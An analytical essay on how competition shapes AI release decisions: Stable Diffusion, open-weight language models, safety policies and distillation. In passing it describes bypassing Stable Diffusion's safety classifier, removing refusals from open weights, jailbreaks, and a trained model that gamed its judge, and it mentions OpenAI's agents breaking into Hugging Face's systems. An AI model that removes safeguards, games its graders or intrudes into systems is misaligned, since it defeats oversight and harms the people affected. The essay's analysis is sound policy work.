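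Belief in openness explains the release at least as well as competition does. The model grew out of work at the University of Munich and the company Runway, whose researchers had published their earlier methods openly. Volunteer groups committed to open research, including LAION and EleutherAI, helped to build it. One of LAION's leaders described the aim in the announcement as "100% open. 100% free." Openness had real benefits for artists, who could run the model on an ordinary gaming computer, use the pictures commercially and adapt the software without asking anyone, and for researchers, who could examine a strong image model directly. The data was open too, so in 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could audit LAION-5B, the larger collection from which Stable Diffusion's training images came, as no outsider could have done with DALL-E's private data. He confirmed about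 a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the collection.

Openness also made commercial sense for Stability AI, a company that few people had heard of. It sold access to a hosted version, DreamStudio, and TokenizedHQ dates the company's $101 million fundraising to 17 October, eight weeks after the release. Either commercial ambition or a sincere belief in openness could explain the release, and the public record doesn't show which did. But even if the company was trying to win customers, there is no sign that a rival forced it to drop a safeguard.

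OpenAI may also have contributed by showing what was possible. In DALL-E 2's risk document, quoted in a report held by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that even a harmless preview could "motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar technology. Stability AI credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen in its announcement. Such imitation probably saved Stability AI some time, although the underlying Munich research predated the DALL-E 2 preview.

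If the capability first appeared with DALL-E 2's preview, the window lasted 138 days, from 6 April to 22 August. An early leak shortened it slightly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered a hosted version. The official publication also came 12 days after the release to researchers, so the date of the leak is doubtful. If the leak came from the research release, it brought public access forward by at most 12 days. Just over a thousand researchers had received the model by then, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), so the weights were unlikely to stay private.

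### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

By October Stability AI had become more cautious and was holding back version 1.5. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that regulators and the public had asked the company to do more to prevent illegal uses. Runway, which had helped create the model and had its own copy, published version 1.5 on 20 October. Stability AI asked Hugging Face, the site hosting the file, to take it down as leaked intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request.

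This release comes closer to passing the test. Stability AI said it was delaying for safety, and Runway, a partner that was also becoming a competitor, ended the delay. Runway stood to gain from public credit for a famous model, and it acted three days after Stability AI's fundraising. But Runway hadn't promised to wait, and it had the same academic tradition of openness behind it. Rivalry over credit is a reasonable guess at its motive, but no document confirms it. The episode is a more direct version of what happened with GPT-2, since Stability AI could hold the model back only as long as everyone else with the weights agreed.

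For version 2.0, in November, Stability AI filtered most sexual images out of the training data. It also replaced the part of the model that interprets prompts, and the new one responded less well to the names of well-known artists. Many users complained that the model was worse, particularly at drawing people. Two weeks later the company published version 2.1 with a looser filter because, it said, the earlier one had removed too many harmless pictures.

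Stability AI did weaken a safeguard under pressure, and it said so. The pressure came from users, and the main competitor was the company's own older model. People who disliked version 2.0 could keep using 1.5, which Stability AI could not withdraw. Once a less restricted version is public, every safer version released later has to compete with it. I count this as a pass for competition in a broad sense, but not for the claim that a rival company forced the change.

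### What people could do with the weights

OpenAI could reject a prompt, inspect the picture and close the user's account. Stable Diffusion came with a safety classifier, a separate program that compared each finished picture with a list of forbidden concepts and blacked out the matches. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* acknowledged that users could readily adjust it. They could also skip it by changing a line or two of code, since the classifier played no part in making the picture. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so users could do all this on a home computer without anyone monitoring them.

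Fine-tuning, meaning a little extra training on chosen examples, mattered more in the long run because it could add things the original developer had left out of the model. In August 2022 Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image model a particular person or object from three to five photographs. The training ties the new subject to a rare word, which a user can then put into any prompt. Google had tried the method on Imagen, its private model, but within weeks outsiders had adapted it to Stable Diffusion.

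Another technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), made the results cheap to produce and share. It leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and learns a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts *d*² numbers. In LoRA, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, so training adjusts only 2*dr* numbers. With *d* = 768 and *r* = 4, that is 6,144 instead of 589,824, or about 1%. The correction fits in a small file that anyone with the base model can download and apply. People used such files to produce art styles, cartoon characters and pornography of real people. Private fine-tuned models could also leak, as happened that October when thieves took one from the company NovelAI.

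### The measured harm

The best-documented harm is sexual imagery of children. In June 2023, ten months after the release of Stable Diffusion, Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff published *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint paper from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn. In a sample of files that Thorn examined from online communities devoted to child abuse, photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material. The researchers expected that share to grow as the tools improved.

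The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, studied one dark web forum where users posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a single month of 2023. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under UK law, including 2,562 realistic enough to be treated like photographs. In a month of 2024, the charity found 3,512 new criminal images on the same forum, 18% more than in the 2023 month. The number of AI-generated abuse videos it recorded rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

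These numbers show that the harm exists, but they are a poor measure of how much of it the 2022 release caused. One forum doesn't represent the whole internet, and the charity's totals depend on where its analysts look. Later models made most of the videos, so the jump in 2025 can't be attributed to Stable Diffusion alone. The evidence linking the harm to open weights is stronger than the evidence linking it to any one release, because the charity found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where no provider could detect them.

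Jang's violation rate for DALL-E 2 was tiny, but it covers only the limited group of trusted users who had access in the preview's first six weeks. Stable Diffusion has no equivalent rate to compare it with, because its developer could not see what people made. The harm done with Stable Diffusion also doesn't show whether competition caused its release. If Stability AI would have published the weights anyway, as the evidence suggests, then competition between companies accounts for little of the abuse that followed, however serious it was.

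## Releasing language models early or openly to win market share

Language models cost far more to train than Stable Diffusion did, yet Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese companies have published the weights of theirs for free. The commercial motives are easier to document than they were in 2022, because executives have discussed them and the licences show what each company hoped to earn.

### Why a firm gives away a costly model

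If the leading closed model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $2 to run, the other $8 pays for training and profit. A developer in fifth place can't charge $10, because customers would rather have the leader's model at that price. But if it publishes its weights, any cloud company can rent the model out for a little over $2, and the leader must cut its price or lose every customer for whom the fifth-best model is good enough. Publishing reduces the leader's profit, and the fifth-placed developer gives up only a margin it was never going to earn.

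A developer that releases a model openly may also gain customers. Outside programmers adapt their tools to the model and build products on it, and many will pay the developer to run it because they lack the hardware. A company that sells chips or rents out servers benefits even more directly, since cheap models increase demand for the machines that run them.

Closed developers have reason to worry about competition from open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that models will become a commodity if open ones stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, which would be disastrous for the leaders' margins. By August 2026, Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

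### Who published, and why

Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked about a week later. Llama 2, released that July, was free for commercial use unless a company already had more than 700 million monthly users, which affected only a few giant rivals. The licence also barred people from using the model's outputs to improve competing models. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it would lose less revenue by publishing them than a closed developer would. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform for AI, as Meta already depended on Apple's for phones.

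DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens through its API, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which R1 nearly matched in performance. Competition probably did not cause this release. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund and had published its earlier models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had argued in 2024 that secrecy would give only a temporary advantage.

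DeepSeek's R1 affected other companies' plans. Within days, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually plain admission that a rival had changed the company's schedule. But he did not name the releases, and OpenAI had already announced that its next model, o3-mini, was a couple of weeks away.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best-documented case of competition leading to an open release. At the end of January 2025, Altman conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, and he told CNBC that without it the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this was a major reason for the release, though not the only one, and he had already raised the idea in a 2022 email to the board. OpenAI postponed the release for more safety tests, and its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous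 as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than the closed o3 and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology, so the release probably did little to reduce the time defenders have to prepare.

Z.ai shows how publishing weights can pay even when sales are small. According to CAISI, it had revenue of $105 million in 2025. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by 17 July, a month after it published GLM-5.2, the market valued it at $65 billion, over 600 times its annual revenue. Investors at that price are paying for future growth, so a reputation for the best open model is worth a lot to the company. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on how open developers make money, reports that Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026 and that usage still grew by 400%.

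Moonshot has tried to earn money from the weights more directly. Its licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Huxiu notes that a start-up with $19 million in revenue, all from hosting models, would owe nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue that had only just begun to offer K3 would have to negotiate. Moonshot sought up to 30% of hosting revenue, and Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026) relays a Reuters report of talks with three American cloud companies. Moonshot had a practical reason to want partners, since it had stopped accepting new users for lack of computing power, as *China's AI firms are winning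 global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports.

These terms do nothing for defenders. They bind companies with revenue to lose, and a criminal who downloads K3 can ignore them.

Two American companies appeared to race each other to release model weights in October 2026. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, takes the timing as a sign of cut-throat competition, since Reflection and Mistral had announced their scores and Meta then released the weights of a stronger model first. But Lambert also notes that Meta had already said it was preparing an open version of Muse Spark, so competition may have determined the week of the release but can't have prompted the plan.

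Nvidia's interest in Beam is easy to see. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal for access to Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre, and every company that later runs Beam will need chips too. Reflection pitches the model at businesses that want control over their data and costs. It chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Meta requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to its model. (Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, puts the threshold at $20 million in revenue; Lambert puts it at $20 million a month.)

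Neither release is likely to have shortened the window. Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests, four months after GLM-5.2 came out, and Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance. That fits the invented example, in which a developer near the front has more to lose commercially by publishing. The releases that could shorten the window come from the leading open developers, which are currently Chinese. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights within 12 days, by 4 November.

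### Less time to test closed models

Competition can also lead developers to rush the release of closed models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from several months to days, and that some testers of the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests.

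Developers are also releasing leading models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average interval between leading releases fell from 213 days in the period that ended in 2024 to 120 days in the next period, and then to 51 days for OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training. They estimate that this gap was 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

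None of these figures measures how much testing was lost. More frequent releases can mean smaller improvements, which need less study, and 114 days is still much longer than the few days the Financial Times described. The GPT-4 tester's account is more worrying, because automated testing might not find a capability that people took two months to notice. If testers miss such a capability, the developer may release the model without a filter for it, and people can start misusing it immediately.

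### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In a May 2026 post about a separate document on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

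The conditions are stricter than the critics' summaries suggest, but the last one gives little protection when the rival's model is open-weight. Users can strip that model's safeguards, so almost any working filter would count as more protective. Much then depends on the judgement about overall risk. If the rival's model can do everything OpenAI's can, relaxing the filters adds little risk because people can already get those capabilities elsewhere. If OpenAI's model is better at writing exploits, relaxing them would give users an ability they couldn't get from the rival's model.

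Anthropic has gone further in making its plans depend on other developers. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that approach in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

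Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets it lower safeguards when a rival is careless. But Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the old promise in response to competitive pressure that it expected but had not yet faced.

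On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No policy required it to pause on its own. Like Google with Imagen in 2022, Anthropic was a leading company that held back while its rivals kept selling, which counts against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. How much time the pause gives defenders depends on what the developers behind Anthropic do.

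### One release is enough

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if it seems beneficial, some will overestimate the benefit. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, so the action happens more often than it should, even if everyone means well and nobody is competing.

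If each of *n* developers independently publishes a dangerous model with probability *p*, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 10% with one developer, 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% with five and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% with ten. Publication goes from unlikely to likely without any developer becoming less cautious.

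Developers' decisions are correlated because they read the same evaluations and answer to some of the same governments. If the shared evidence is alarming half the time and nobody publishes, and each developer has a 20% chance of publishing the other half, then each publishes 10% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one release is lower than the formula gives. If all developers made the same decision, adding more of them would not change the chance of a release.

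Competition has the opposite effect. A developer that expects a rival to publish soon may decide to publish first, which raises *p* even before anyone has published. The last column below assumes that this fear doubles each developer's probability of publishing from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Developers | Independent, *p* = 0.1 | Partly shared evidence | Identical decisions | Fear of coming second, *p* = 0.2 |
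|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% (no rival) |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% | 89% |

The formula also gives every developer the same *p*, which is clearly wrong. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its main models as a matter of policy. If one capable developer has a *p* close to 1, the number of other developers hardly matters, and persuading a cautious company to be more cautious achieves almost nothing. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by discussing the evidence together or acting only if a majority agrees. That is hard for competing companies, especially when some are in China and others in the United States.

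### Which safeguards survive publication

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 indicate what protection remains when a user runs the weights without the developer's filters. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It also resisted public jailbreaks moderately well, and they often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step, with up to 300 messages for each. Its refusals evidently depended more on whether a request sounded malicious than on the harm the work could do.

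GLM-5.2 refused sensitive biology questions more often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but less often than the American ones. It also resisted all the publicly known attacks that CAISI used to try to hijack an AI agent through a planted email or document. This resistance protects users from outside attackers but doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. This starker result is compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's exploit-building exercises more than its openly malicious questions. Both evaluations understate how easily people could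 misuse GLM-5.2, because neither result depended on altering the model. CAISI calls its findings a lower bound, since it left the refusals in place and a determined user would remove them.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it, and recommends that anyone who deploys it add further guardrails. Mistral has published one such guardrail, Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images. Guardrails like this are useful to a company that wants a safe product, but an attacker will leave them switched off.

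### Removing the knowledge before release

A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of training, so that the published model never learns it. Moonshot says it removed data related to hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and practice environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

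Moonshot tested the released model on an unpublished in-house benchmark in which models find and exploit software flaws. It scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, so the released model failed twice as many tasks. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 scored only 33.3% on the same test. The released model therefore improved on K3 by 47.7 points, about five sixths of the 57.2-point gain without the precautions.

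The measure slowed the improvement a little, if the test, which outsiders have not seen, is reliable. It also did Moonshot little commercial harm. By the company's account, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and scores like that help sell models. Competing developers may be able to take such precautions because customers hardly notice them. Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

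Filtering training data works better when dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from other knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of such text, far more than it takes to remove refusals, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate, because much of it is ordinary knowledge of how programs work.

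### Risk compared with what?

Supporters of open models object that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They said an analyst should describe the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that open models make things worse. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. For automated discovery of software flaws, they saw little sign of added risk, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They did find a marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which fits the record of Stable Diffusion.

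The framework is sound, but its finding on hacking is out of date. In 2026 government testers ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated attack that had stalled GLM-5.2. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The steps include scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. A search engine can explain each step and a scanner can automate a few, but neither can carry out a long sequence and adapt when a step fails. The UK institute now describes the hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

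This is stronger evidence of added capability than of added harm. Skilled attackers could already complete such a sequence, and the simulated network had no defenders. Closed models can also be made to give some of the same help. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in models from xAI and Google. The developers can at least fix those jailbreaks. Open models also help defenders. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks such examples are overrated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

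A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so anyone who already had that model gained no hacking capability from K3.1 Pro. But K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than K3, which was published three months earlier. Developers that measure marginal risk against the best open model available will nearly always find it small, even as the total risk grows with each release. OpenAI's rival-release clause and Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier both allow this. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the accumulated risk, but it would make the last developer to publish look responsible for everything earlier developers had already released.

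## How a rival's model is copied through its outputs, and how much carries over

A developer that keeps its weights private still sells the model's answers, and a competitor can buy those answers and train on them, a practice called distillation. The competitor doesn't get the original weights and still has to build its own model, so how much distillation matters to defenders depends on how much time it saves the competitor.

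### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of a large, slow network (the teacher) from a small one that was cheap to run (the student). A network that chooses between options gives each option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

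*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Take a language model that has to continue "The cat sat on the" and has only three words to choose from:

| Word | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| sofa | 4 | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| carrot | 0 | 0.2% | 12.2% |

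Ordinary training tells the student only that the right word was "mat". The teacher's probabilities also show that "sofa" was a reasonable guess and "carrot" a bad one, and the higher temperature makes this easier to learn from. The student's penalty for differing from the teacher is the cross-entropy,

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ,

where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, both at the high temperature. A student that matches the teacher exactly has a penalty of 0.95 in this example. If another student has the scores of "sofa" and "carrot" the wrong way round, its penalty is 1.16, although both students give "mat" the same probability and ordinary training could not tell them apart.

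When the correct answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term for getting them right:

loss = *w T*² *H*(*p*, *q*) + (1 − *w*) *H*(*y*, *q*₁).

Here *y* puts all the probability on the correct answer, *q*₁ is the student's output at temperature 1, and *w* sets the balance. The factor *T*² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Results were usually best when the correct answers were given much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

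On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146 after ordinary training. Distillation from the large network cut the small network's errors to 74, closing about nine tenths of the gap. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

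### What a rival can do with text alone

Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it produces. If they asked the model above to finish the sentence a thousand times, they would see "carrot" about twice, so reconstructing the probabilities would take an enormous number of requests. Rivals instead train their own models on the text itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that "distillation" is strictly the wrong word for this, but nearly everyone uses it.

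The rival first collects questions that cover the skills it wants and sends them to the teacher. It then filters the answers, for instance by checking mathematical results against known solutions, running code to see if it works, and throwing out duplicates. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model on what is left. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training minimises

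loss = −Σₜ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

which means making each token of the teacher's answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, showed how cheap such copying could be. They started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more, with answers, for under $500. Fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. These costs don't include what Meta spent training LLaMA.

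Results like this led many people to think that closed developers would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by fine-tuning models of several sizes on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters judged around 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse.

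The raters had been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The imitation did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself when asked again. It had copied ChatGPT's confident tone but not the knowledge behind it. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data.

Narrow imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of one particular test. This is what happened to the scores on that test:

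| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow imitation closed almost two thirds of the larger model's gap. For misuse, this result is more worrying than the headline finding is reassuring, because someone who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need the whole range of abilities that a company competing with ChatGPT does. But answering trivia questions is very different from writing exploits, and the experiment doesn't show that a hard skill would transfer as easily.

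### Copying the reasoning

Newer models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Training on traces lets the student imitate the method as well as the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the most influential experiment with traces. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Roughly three quarters were R1's worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, of which DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It then fine-tuned smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on the whole set.

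DeepSeek also checked whether the small models could have learned as much by themselves. It trained one by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Both versions started from the same kind of Alibaba model with 32 billion weights.

| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
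| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, even though the other model had been through more than 10,000 steps of training. A much smaller distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME to GPT-4o's 9.3%, but only 33.8% on the science test to GPT-4o's 49.9%. Science questions require more factual knowledge, and a small model has less room to store it.

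These results changed the earlier view for reasoning. They don't contradict Gudibande and colleagues, because DeepSeek used almost 30 times as much data as they did, checked most of it, concentrated on a few subjects and started from far better base models. Epoch AI's notes say that DeepSeek matched probabilities, as Hinton did. But the R1 paper describes plain fine-tuning on generated text, so a rival could have used the same method if it could get the traces.

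Closed developers usually hide the full reasoning traces or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on the traces that commercial models do provide. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 3.4% after training on answers alone and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from Gemini, Claude or GPT models. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11% with answers alone and 12 to 16% with traces. Before this training, the model scored under 1% on GSM8K, which suggests it often failed to answer in the expected form. Some of the large gain on GSM8K may therefore have come from learning the format.

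Hiding the reasoning trace does not fully prevent this kind of copying. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separate model to write a plausible trace for each final answer from GPT-5.6-Luna, which shows no reasoning. A student model trained on the invented traces and the answers scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than one trained on the answers alone, and 6.4 points higher on a set of MATH problems. The extra gain came from the separate model's reasoning, so the student learned from both models.

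### Agent transcripts and grading

An AI agent works through a long task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A student model can train on records of these sessions as well as on reasoning traces. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model trained on Claude's sessions. The student used every type of action that Claude used. But its patterns of tool use overlapped with Claude's by 20.4% when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed, so closer resemblance to Claude was barely associated with success. The student looks to have copied Claude's style of working, much as earlier students copied the style of their teachers' prose.

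Imitation works less well on long tasks because the student is trained only on situations the teacher encountered. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example to follow. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the student attempt the tasks itself while consulting a stronger model whose internals are hidden, then trains it on those attempts. The student later succeeded 59.8% of the time without the adviser, against 55.4% for a student that imitated the adviser's responses and 52.1% for one that learned from its own unaided successes. The adviser helped, but most of the student's ability did not depend on it.

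The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This would be useful for tasks that have no single right answer to check against. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests for Claude to grade answers this way, and others for it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

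Nathan Lambert, who writes about how open models are trained, doubts that grading by a rival's model contributes much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that graders are unreliable in reinforcement learning and that the strongest models cost too much to use for it. DeepSeek's experience supports him on reliability. When it used a model to judge helpfulness, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to produce whatever the judge scored highly. The cost argument is weaker, at least at R1's scale. An early version of R1 produced about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning. Grading them with a closed model that read 10,000 tokens per answer, at $3 per million tokens, would cost about $160,000. Reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since then, and the best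 models cost more to use.

Some of the teacher's skill can pass to the student without training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks and turns the differences into written instructions for the student. In the setting tested, the instructions worked as well as changing the student's weights. If that holds more widely, an attacker with an ordinary open model and a good set of instructions could gain some of a closed model's skill without paying for training.

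### What the answers cost

For *N* exchanges that each contain *a* tokens of input and *b* tokens of output, at prices *P* and *Q* per token, the bill is

cost = *N*(*aP* + *bQ*).

In February 2026 Anthropic put the number of exchanges in the campaigns it had detected at more than 16 million. Epoch AI uses a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which came from Lambert. Assume that half of these are input at $3 per million and half are output at $15 per million, roughly what a mid-priced closed model has charged. Each exchange then costs 9 cents, and

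16,000,000 × $0.09 = $1.44 million.

The total would be closer to $0.5 million if nearly all the tokens were input, as often happens when an agent rereads a long file, and $2.4 million if nearly all were output. With a model that cost five times as much, the middle figure would be $7.2 million.

The $1.44 million is about 1.4% of the $100 million reported for GPT-4, but almost five times the $294,000 that DeepSeek gives for turning its base model into R1. The R1 figure excludes the base model, experiments on smaller models and salaries, so it greatly understates the cost of developing R1. A distiller saves mostly on the research needed to find out what works.

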